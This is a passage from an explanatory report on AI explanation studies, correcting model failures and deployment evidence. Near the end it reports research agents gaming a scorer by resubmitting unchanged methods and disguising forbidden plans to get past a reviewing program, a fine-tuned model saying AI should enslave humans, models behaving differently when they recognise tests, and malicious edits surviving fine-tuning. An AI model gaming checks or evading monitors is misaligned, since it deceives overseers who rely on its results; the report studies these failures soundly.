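The confidence score was also hard to improve on. The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. A participant who took more care over those 25 would have looked closely at nearly every error. An explanation could help further only by helping people correct those seven errors or find the eighth.

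The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. It made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt the AI's answer must still find the right one.

The LSAT result shows how persuasive a well-written justification can be, but it is weak evidence about faithful explanations. The AI could not produce good explanations for these questions, so the researchers took arguments for the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote similar ones for the wrong answers. Participants therefore read a person's best argument for each answer rather than an account of how the AI had reached it.

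### Showing people how the model works

If a model is simple enough, users can see the calculation itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps people notice the model's mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results.

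All participants saw the same apartments and predictions. Some could also see the model's formula, while others could not. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. The two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers deliberately included an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model added over $1 million for the bathrooms alone, so its prediction was far too high.

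In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. They were slightly more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-feature black box. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where its predictions were better than theirs. On the trap apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the model's price less than people who could not (p = 0.003).

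DARPA's psychologists had expected a better mental model to lead to better decisions and more appropriate trust. In this experiment, people who understood the model better were worse at correcting its most serious error, even though the formula in front of them contained the reason for that error.

The other experiments help explain why. The second used lower prices and produced the same pattern. In the third, participants estimated the price of every apartment before they learned that there was a model, and those who later saw a formula corrected the trap price as well as everyone else. In the fourth, some participants saw a message in red pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula made smaller corrections, as before, but with it there was no significant difference.

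Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. Participants in the first two experiments also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own, and an accurate guess might instead have caused the effect by fixing a high price in their minds. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out this step, so distraction is the more likely cause. The participants were not estate agents, though, and an expert might notice that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is unusual despite the extra numbers.

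### Making people think first

The third apartment experiment suggests that people catch more errors if they form a view before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea and two other ways of making people think. Doctors already use similar methods, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions.

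The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then pick a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, but in a quarter of the cases its advice was wrong because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, how much each replacement would reduce the carbohydrates, and how similar the flavours were.

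Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, and one version added a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. A further condition had no AI. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
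| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Making people think reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

Their overall accuracy was almost the same as that of people who saw the advice immediately. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages in the table imply that accuracy on those questions fell from roughly 72% to 67%, which cancelled out most of the gain on the others. The participants had become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Forcing people to think is therefore most useful where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. In this task, the simulated AI alone would have been more accurate than the participants were with its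 help.

On the questionnaire, people rated their trust in the system at an average of 3.91 out of 5 when the advice appeared immediately and 3.72 when they had to think first, but the difference was not significant. People who reported more trust accepted more of the AI's wrong answers about which ingredient to remove, but not significantly more of its right ones. A designer who chose the interface with the highest trust rating might have chosen the one that most encouraged overreliance.

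Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether some people benefited more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that the method helps the first group more is mixed.

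### What many experiments show together

In their meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. This makes results measured on different scales comparable.

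People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23), so on average it would have been more accurate to leave the task entirely to the person or entirely to the AI. The result depended heavily on which of them was better:

| Better performer alone | People with AI compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Person | g = 0.46 |
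| AI | g = −0.54 |

In nearly all these experiments, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to follow it. One experiment in their collection tested different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

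Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that adds or removes an explanation, because the studies also differed in their tasks, users and models. Averaging across different kinds of explanation could also hide one that helps. The researchers nevertheless recommend that the field focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

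Most of these studies used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, including language models and image generators. AI agents found and read the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. The main findings, from 1,955 results in 420 papers, are similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

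One new result is that experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). This could mean that language models give more useful explanations than the highlighted words of earlier systems, or that fluent explanations persuade people to accept more of the AI's answers, which improves their accuracy whenever the AI is better than they are. The analysis did not separate cases in which the AI was right from cases in which it was wrong, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and call these findings exploratory.

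The experiments with generative AI confirm that people benefit from its help but often fail to make the best use of it. They suggest that explanations may have become more useful, but don't show that people now reject more wrong answers. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so it may be of little use for judging the most capable models of 2026.

### Is the answer cheap to check?

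Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the beer review experiment, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. A person asks an AI whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and it answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This takes much less time than finding a route, and it works even if the AI is wrong more often than the person would be. Computer scientists know many problems like this, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

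A list of influential features usually does not help in this way. If a system predicts that a defendant will be arrested again and lists his age and past crimes, a judge learns what influenced the prediction but not whether it will come true. Someone who reads a highlighted sentence in a beer review still has to read the rest in case the reviewer changes their mind at the end. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. The drawn route, for example, is useful even if the AI found it by a completely different method.

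They tested the idea against 29 published results:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Did people with AI do better than either alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified explanations by whether they allowed verification after the results were public. The classification is not always obvious, since written arguments appear in both groups. A stricter test would have independent judges classify the explanations without knowing the results.

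Making an answer possible to verify is not enough if people have no reason to check it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, which is not in the table, the explanations did offer a way to check. When the AI was wrong, its list of recognised ingredients left out the main source of carbohydrates, and participants could have found this out by comparing the list with the photograph. About half the people without an AI identified the right ingredient, so many participants could have made this check. Yet among those who saw the advice immediately, only 8% got these questions right. The trap apartment is a similar case, because the price of each bathroom was on the screen.

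The cost of checking matters too. Suppose an answer is right with probability q, a mistake costs L, and a check costs c and catches every mistake. Checking every answer is worthwhile only if

c < (1 − q) · L.

If a mistake wastes an hour of work and the model is right 80% of the time, it is worth spending up to 12 minutes to check each answer, but only 72 seconds if the model is right 98% of the time. As models improve, people have good reason to check less, so explanations have to make checking faster if people are to catch the remaining mistakes.

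An explanation may also make one answer easy to check but not another. A route through a maze proves that it has a solution, but proving that it has none means ruling out every route. If a network classifies a chest X-ray as pneumonia, the explanation can highlight a cloudy patch for the radiologist to examine. If the classification is "no pneumonia", there is no single patch to highlight, so she has to read the whole film. Such explanations would help her catch false alarms more than missed cases, though missed cases may be more dangerous.

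### Should verification replace explanation?

Other critics think that the field has been producing the wrong sort of explanation. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) presents the Explanation Scorecard, which grew out of discussions with developers in DARPA's programme. It ranks explanations by how much they help users work out for themselves how a system behaves:

| Level | What the user gets |
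|---|---|
| 1 | The features the system used |
| 2 | Examples it got right |
| 3 | Examples it got wrong |
| 4 | The rules or reasons behind its decisions |
| 5 | The reasons for its failures |
| 6 | A way to explore how changes to the input would affect the output |
| 7 | A way to give feedback that improves the system and its explanations |

Early in DARPA's programme, five of the 11 teams had systems offering only Level 1 explanations. The researchers later scored 34 systems from the wider literature and concluded that many still gave low-level explanations. The apartment-price models scored 1, and the tank game with reward bars scored 3. No system had a final score of 5, the level for explaining failures, although DARPA had wanted users to know why a system erred. One system did explain its failures, but it scored 6 because it also let users explore. Level 6 was one of the most common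 scores, and two systems reached Level 7.

As part of a broader critique, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites the Scorecard as showing that most systems fail to support the understanding that trust requires, and that interactive adaptation, Level 7, contributes most to users' understanding. Both claims go further than the Scorecard study. It found shallow explanations in "many" systems, and it put interactive adaptation at the top of the scale because of a theory about how people learn. The Scorecard researchers scored published descriptions and did not test whether users of a Level 7 system understood it better or made better decisions.

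Afroogh and colleagues' central argument does not depend on the Scorecard. If the simpler model behind a post-hoc explanation were completely faithful, they argue, people could use it to understand the original, which would then no longer be a black box. So an explanation of a real black box must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They think further attempts to repair post-hoc methods may only add to the confusion.

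One proposal is to replace explanation with verification. Experts in the relevant field would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They would then certify how well it performs, without claiming to explain how it works inside. People could then rely on the system because of its record. The proposal also includes systems adapted to particular groups of users, and technical research on what models compute.

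The argument about faithfulness is too strong. An explanation can leave out most of what a network computes and still be right about the part that matters to the user. Erasing the metal token shows whether an explanation that cites it is faithful on that point, even though the rest of the network remains unexplained.

Certification would also not show the radiologist whether a particular answer is right. Afroogh and colleagues want to verify a system's performance over many cases, while Fok and Weld want users to be able to verify a single answer. Even if the hospital bought a certified network, she would still need a good confidence score, a quick way to check the answer, or time to read the film herself.

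Explanations also have uses that the experiments on decisions did not test. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, and Fok and Weld exclude debugging and auditing from their argument. A developer can spend days investigating one suspicious explanation, and this is worthwhile if it leads to a fault that affects thousands of cases. Explanations can be useful even if nine out of ten suspicions they raise are wrong, provided that the developer tests each one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their own model's formula this way, although it had distracted their participants. They could see from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, so they knew how to design an apartment that it would misprice.

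People may also need an explanation to contest a decision. The Scorecard study describes a system that shows loan applicants a small change in the data that would have led to a different result. An applicant might learn that the lender would have approved her loan if her income had been $45,000 instead of $30,000. If she actually earns $50,000, she has found a mistake that she can prove with a payslip. A certificate of the model's overall accuracy would not help her, because even an accurate model can reject someone based on a wrong record.

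An explanation has to be faithful to the model if an applicant is to use it to appeal a decision. If an explanation from a separate model gives income as the reason when the real reason was a missed payment, the applicant will appeal on the wrong issue. Researchers could test such explanations by planting errors in volunteers' records and measuring how many the volunteers find and successfully challenge.

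## How can a failure be corrected, and how is the correction tested?

A loan applicant who finds the wrong income on her record can have the decision on her loan corrected. But if the fault is in the model, it will affect later applicants too, so the lender has to change the model, its data or the software around it. Such a change can appear to work without helping users.

### Four tests of a correction

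Suppose developers have retrained the pneumonia network so that it no longer relies on the metal token. Evaluators need to check four things:

1. **The failure is gone.** The network correctly reads films like those it used to misread, including ones the developers did not use for the repair.
2. **Related cases improve too.** The repair also works for a token of another shape, or in another corner of the film.
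3. **Unrelated behaviour is no worse.** The network still correctly reads the films it read correctly before.
4. **The repair lasts.** It survives the next round of training and a change of conditions, such as a new scanner.

A repair can fail the third test without anyone noticing. Suppose evaluators run both versions of a network on the same 10,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
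|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 8,750 | 250 |
| **Old version wrong** | 300 | 700 |

The repair fixes 300 errors but introduces 250 new ones, so accuracy rises only from 90.0% to 90.5%. If each case belongs to a different user, 250 people now get a wrong answer where the network was previously right. The new errors may also be concentrated in one group of cases. If all 250 were among 1,000 films of children, and the repair fixed none of the old errors there, accuracy on children's films would drop by 25 percentage points.

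Running both versions on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise, because only the 550 cases on which they differ affect the result. The half-point gain has a margin of error of about 0.46 points. With a separate set of 10,000 cases for each version, the margin would be about 0.82 points, too large to distinguish the gain from chance.

The decision to release the new version also depends on how serious the errors are. If the 300 fixed errors were missed pneumonias and the 250 new ones are unnecessary second looks, the hospital should probably release it.

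### Reweighting the data and retraining the last layer

Developers can remove a shortcut's advantage by changing the training data. Suppose they have 1,000 films:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| **Token** | 450 | 50 |
| **No token** | 50 | 450 |

A rule that reports pneumonia whenever it detects a token is right on 900 of the 1,000 films. The best remedy is to collect more films of the two rare kinds, those with pneumonia but no token and those with a token but no pneumonia. If the developers cannot find any, they can count each of the 100 rare films nine times. All four groups then carry equal weight, and the token rule is right only half the time, so training no longer favours it.

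They may not have to retrain the whole network. A network that relies on the token may also have learned a good deal about lungs, and the fault may lie mainly in how the last layer combines the two. In that case they can do the following:

1. Keep every layer except the last one fixed.
2. Run the reweighted films through the network and record the activations that enter the last layer.
3. Fit new last-layer weights that predict the labels from those activations.
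4. Test the result on other films, with tokens added and erased.

Retraining only the last layer takes far fewer films and much less computing than full retraining, because that layer may have about a thousand weights in a network of several million. But it cannot add lung features that the earlier layers never learned. Those layers also still detect the token, so a later round of training on unbalanced data could bring the shortcut back. Weighting the rare films heavily also magnifies labelling errors, since one mislabelled film among them now counts as nine. Somebody also has to know about the token and record which films contain it.

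In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, balancing the pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals improved the network's results in Indiana but lowered its score on new films from those hospitals. A developer who looked only at the lower score would have rejected a correction that worked.

### Penalising the shortcut

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what training optimises. They mark the irrelevant part of each film with a mask A, which is 1 for every pixel of the token and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

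L + λ · Σ_j (A_j · ∂f/∂x_j)²

where L is the usual loss, f is the network's output, x_j is the brightness of pixel j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each film, the training procedure computes how much the output would change with a small change in each pixel. It squares these sensitivities inside the marked area, adds them up, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total along with the ordinary loss.

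Suppose one version of the network uses the token and has a loss of 0.20 and a squared sensitivity of 0.50, while another ignores it and has a loss of 0.22 and a squared sensitivity of 0.01. With λ = 1 the totals are 0.70 and 0.23, so training favours the version that ignores the token. With λ = 0.01 they are 0.205 and 0.2201, so training favours the shortcut. Developers therefore have to try several values of λ and compare the resulting networks on films where the shortcut does not work.

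The penalty covers only small changes in brightness, so the output could be insensitive to a slightly darker token and still drop when the token disappears. Evaluators should therefore test the repaired network the way they diagnosed the old one, by erasing the token or swapping it between films. A mask also doesn't help against a shortcut that has no location, such as a scanner's contrast setting.

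### Corrections that users make themselves

Both methods need a developer, but DARPA hoped users might correct a system themselves. Berkeley's driving system took advice in ordinary language. Before the programme began, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) described a classifier whose internal numbers users could adjust. DARPA cited this work in its call as an example of a basic explanation interface and asked for systems that could explain more complex models.

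In explanatory debugging, the system shows the reasons for a prediction and the user corrects those reasons directly. The prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. Its classifier estimated how likely each word was to occur in each kind of message:

P(word | topic) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages on that topic, and p is an extra count, normally 1, that keeps the probability above zero. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Suppose it uses 100 words, and the training messages on each topic contain those words 400 times in total. If "stanley" occurs three times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones, its probability is 4/500 for hockey and 1/500 for baseball, so each "stanley" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 4.

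A user who knows that hockey teams compete for the Stanley Cup can drag the bar for "stanley" upwards. If this raises p for hockey from, say, 1 to 6, the hockey probability becomes 9/505, and each "stanley" now multiplies the odds by almost 9. Users can also add or remove words, see at once which predictions have changed, and undo any change they make.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the system on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with only ten labelled messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. One group had the explanations and could change words or label messages. The other could only label messages. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1:

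| | Explanations and word changes | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words used during the task | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with explanations built the better classifier during the task, and scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood it. But when the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the people who had only supplied labels had the better classifiers. This group had labelled almost four times as many messages, and after the same number of actions it never did better than the group with explanations.

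Explanatory debugging is therefore most useful when labels are scarce or the user has little time. Someone who can label 182 messages may get better results by doing so and letting the program use every word. EluciDebug began with only ten words partly because a longer list might have overwhelmed users. So the final row also suggests that keeping a model explainable can reduce its accuracy when there is plenty of data.

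The method worked because each bar on the screen corresponded to a number the classifier used. A deep network has no single weight for "stanley", or for a cloudy patch in the left lung. A user could still mark the metal token as irrelevant, but a developer would have to turn that mark into a penalty and retrain the network.

### Editing a fact in a language model

Model editing is an attempt to make equally direct corrections in a large language model. It changes a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the most common approach, "locate-then-edit". Their example comes from a test set that replaces known facts with new ones. The model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit should change this to "English":

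1. Find the token whose internal state does most to determine the answer. This is often the last token of the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
2. Find the layer at which a change to that state most effectively changes the answer.
3. Use gradient descent to find a state m that makes the model answer "English" when it replaces the layer's normal output.
4. Change the layer's weights W by an amount Δ, so that its usual input k for "Darrieux" now produces m.

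The aim of the last step is (W + Δ)k ≈ m. For a single edit, the smallest change that achieves this exactly is

Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The same formula shows how an edit can affect other facts. For a different input k′, the layer's output shifts by (m − Wk) · (kᵀk′)/(kᵀk). If k′ is orthogonal to k, the fraction is zero and the output doesn't change. If the fraction is 0.3, the output for k′ shifts by 30% of the change meant only for Darrieux. Editing methods therefore also try to preserve the layer's outputs for a sample of other text, but no sample covers everything the model has learned.

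Researchers had reported success rates of around 96% for published model-editing methods. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a model's answers to questions it had actually got wrong, making one edit at a time. After editing, Llama-2-7b-chat answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly. The best method reached 61.1% and the worst 1.2%.

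Much of the gap came from how earlier researchers scored the answers. Their tests supplied the correct preceding words as the model wrote, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the expected "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The older tests would have scored only the date at the start. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8b, letting the model finish its answers lowered the success rate of a fine-tuning method called FT-M from 100% to 20.2%, and that of ROME, a locate-then-edit method, from 95.4% to 47.8%.

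A company that maintained a model this way would have to keep making edits. Yang and colleagues therefore made 1,000 in a row, then tested both the edited facts and a set of unrelated questions. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| Method | Edited facts answered correctly | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| WISE | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 2.2% | 100% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.0% |
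| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

FT-M retained the most edits but destroyed nearly everything else the researchers tested, while GRACE preserved the unrelated answers but corrected almost nothing. For these two methods, either measure alone would be misleading. MEMIT did better when it made all its edits in one batch, but no method that can edit in batches reached 30% on 1,000 edits.

Liu and colleagues tested whether an edit carries over to related sentences. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, then had the edited models complete both the original sentence and its negation, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the edit changed her mother language to English, a model that had learned the new fact should not complete the negated sentence with "English". With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new answer appeared in 98.2% of the original sentences and 69.4% of the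 negated ones in one dataset.

A possible reason is that these models process text from left to right, so the state at "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit therefore adds the same push towards "English" in both sentences, and the later layers have to cancel it in the sentence with "is not".

The paper overstates this result by calling it a complete collapse of all nine methods on all four datasets. On one dataset, MEMIT gave the new answer to only 6.2% of the negated sentences, though it also succeeded on only 77.5% of the original ones. Part of the problem may also be that language models handle negation badly in general. To separate this from the effects of editing, researchers would need to know how often an unedited model completes "is not" with the old answer.

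In a test without negation, Liu and colleagues asked another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT, whether the new statements were true or false. On one dataset, the edited model had completed sentences with the new answers 93.4% of the time, but its accuracy on the true-or-false questions was 37.3%, so it usually failed to recognise the same statements as true.

Edits can also disappear when developers train the model again. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models and then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose), mainly on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. Across 254 configurations, edits generally decayed, but by very different amounts. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit, a common form of fine-tuning that uses little computing power cut the edits' success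 rate from 93.23% to 50.45%. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning all the weights cut it only from 99.10% to 98.74%.

This unpredictability also matters for security. Someone could distribute a model with a malicious edit, and a company that fine-tuned the model could not assume that fine-tuning had removed the edit. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the edited layers, or only the unedited layers, removed edits more effectively than training all the layers.

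The figures in these three papers show that a model can repeat a corrected sentence and still fail all the other tests of a correction. The models are small and mostly several years old, so we cannot tell from these figures how well editing would work on the largest models of 2026.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread much further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

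The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but in these examples users asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not show the broader change, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. What the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered.

These examples were not meant as a correction, but developers use the same kind of training to correct language models. A developer who fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples to change its coding style might rerun the coding tests and find nothing wrong. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite the example of consistency training, a remedy for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), which can reinforce misaligned tendencies that a model already has. Tests for unrelated damage therefore need to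 cover the model's general conduct as well as its skills.

### Filters and handovers

Developers can leave the model as it is and change what happens before or after it runs. If a language model has an outdated fact, the software can look up the current one in a database and include it in the prompt. If a model sometimes gives dangerous instructions, a filter can stop them from reaching the user. A typical filter takes five steps to build and run:

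1. Developers collect examples of the failure, along with harmless replies that resemble it.
2. They train a separate classifier to tell these apart.
3. They choose a threshold for its score.
4. In use, the classifier scores each reply before the user sees it.
5. If the score exceeds the threshold, the software blocks the reply or sends it to a person.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day, and 20 of them would produce the failure. A filter that catches 90% of the bad replies and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will stop 18 bad replies and about 100 harmless ones. If a person takes five minutes to review each one, the reviews will take nearly ten hours a day. A company with one reviewer would have to hurry the reviews, build a better filter or block some harmless replies without review.

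A handover can be simpler when the software can detect the condition under which the failure occurs. In the earlier example of 10,000 films, the network misread 200 of the 500 taken with portable scanners. Suppose the hospital sends these 500 to the radiologist without a flag and she reads 85% correctly. Errors on portable films then fall from 200 to 75, and overall accuracy rises from 95.15% to 96.4%. If a tenth of the portable films have no scanner name in their records, 50 will still go to the network, which will misread about 20. The hospital can look for such gaps by comparing the routing records with a list of films that staff have checked by hand.

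A separate filter or routing rule has an advantage over model editing, because further training of the model cannot erase it. But further training can make it obsolete. A retrained model may express the same dangerous instructions in words the filter was not built to detect, or it may read portable films well enough that sending them to a radiologist wastes the radiologist's time. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests whenever they change the model, the filter or the routing rule.

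### Automated searches for a correction

A developer may have to try many corrections before one works, and AI agents can now do much of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes language models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. In the larger August study, Chen and colleagues tested the results more thoroughly. They covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, invented claims and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data.

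Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score before trying again. For sycophancy, nearly all the agents' methods trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data.

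The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For each failure, the agents had to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Progress on each benchmark was measured as the share of the gap to 100% that a method closed, so an improvement from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which discouraged agents from fixing one version of a failure and ignoring the others. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scored 30%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. In a separate experiment, methods that agents had developed on a single benchmark did not generalise.

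For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The researchers then tested selected methods with Petri, a tool that uses simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Models corrected with these methods did better than the original model for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on other models up to 4.7 times as large.

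To check for unrelated damage, the researchers tested general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient because, on a test of 500 questions with scores near 70%, each interval would extend about four points either way, so a model could lose seven points and still pass. The rule also does not cover abilities outside these three areas, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

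The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for correcting seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human participants 20%. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would typically be about 8 points too high. The comparison is therefore better evidence that agents can search quickly than that they have better ideas.

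Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping it would score higher by chance. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the methods in the main results was flagged, but the monitor may have missed some cheating.

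In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, in about 60 hours. The best set contained around 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had used Petri scores to choose this data, so the 65% does not come from an independent test.

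The researchers rejected any data that made the model more likely to recognise a test, because such data can make a correction look effective when the model's behaviour in real use has not changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the tests it does not recognise and 5% of those it does. If it recognises one test in five, its measured failure rate is 25%. If training raises recognition to four in five and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 10%. Excluding such data helps only as far as researchers can detect when the model recognises a test.

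Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Applying a method to a larger model shows that it can work on that model, but not that the correction will last. Developers who apply the correction before other training would have to repeat the safety tests after that training.

An automated search for a correction also needs a failure it can measure. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a configuration error makes impossible to solve within the permitted limits. A model passes only if it stops without the answer. Agents could now use such a test to search for a correction, but Anthropic would then need different exercises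 to check whether the correction had worked.

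## When is the evidence enough to put a model to use?

Once a corrected model has passed its tests, someone has to decide which jobs, if any, to use it for. The pneumonia network may be good enough to reorder the radiologist's worklist, where a mistake delays a film by an hour, but not good enough to clear films that nobody else will read.

Safety engineers therefore judge a system for a stated use. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that they begin by drawing a boundary between what the designers are responsible for and the system's environment. If the hospital leaves the rule that sends portable films to the radiologist outside this boundary, nobody has to show that the rule works. The engineers also state the conditions their judgement covers, such as films of adults from two named scanners.

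An evaluation should also cover the safeguards used with a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a developer can publish a language model's weights or let people use the model only through an API, a connection to the developer's own computers. A filter on the API can block dangerous replies, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Tests of the model with its filter are therefore not evidence that publishing the weights would be safe.

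### The cost of an unchecked error

Suppose a company uses a language model to enter invoices into its accounts. An error that nobody notices costs $500 on average, and it costs $10 to have an employee check an entry. If the model gets an entry wrong with probability q, leaving it unchecked costs an average of 500q dollars. Unchecked use is cheaper if

500q < 10, or q < 2%.

The company tests the model on 100 invoices and finds no errors. By the 3/n rule, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would make unchecked use cost $15 per invoice. To bring that limit below 2%, the company needs to test more than 150 invoices without an error, or about 240 if it finds one error.

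The 95% confidence level behind this rule is a choice. A manager who considered every error rate equally likely before the test would expect a rate of about 1% after 100 clean trials. At $5 per invoice, unchecked use would then seem worthwhile. The stricter 95% standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop checking, which makes sense if the decision would be hard to reverse.

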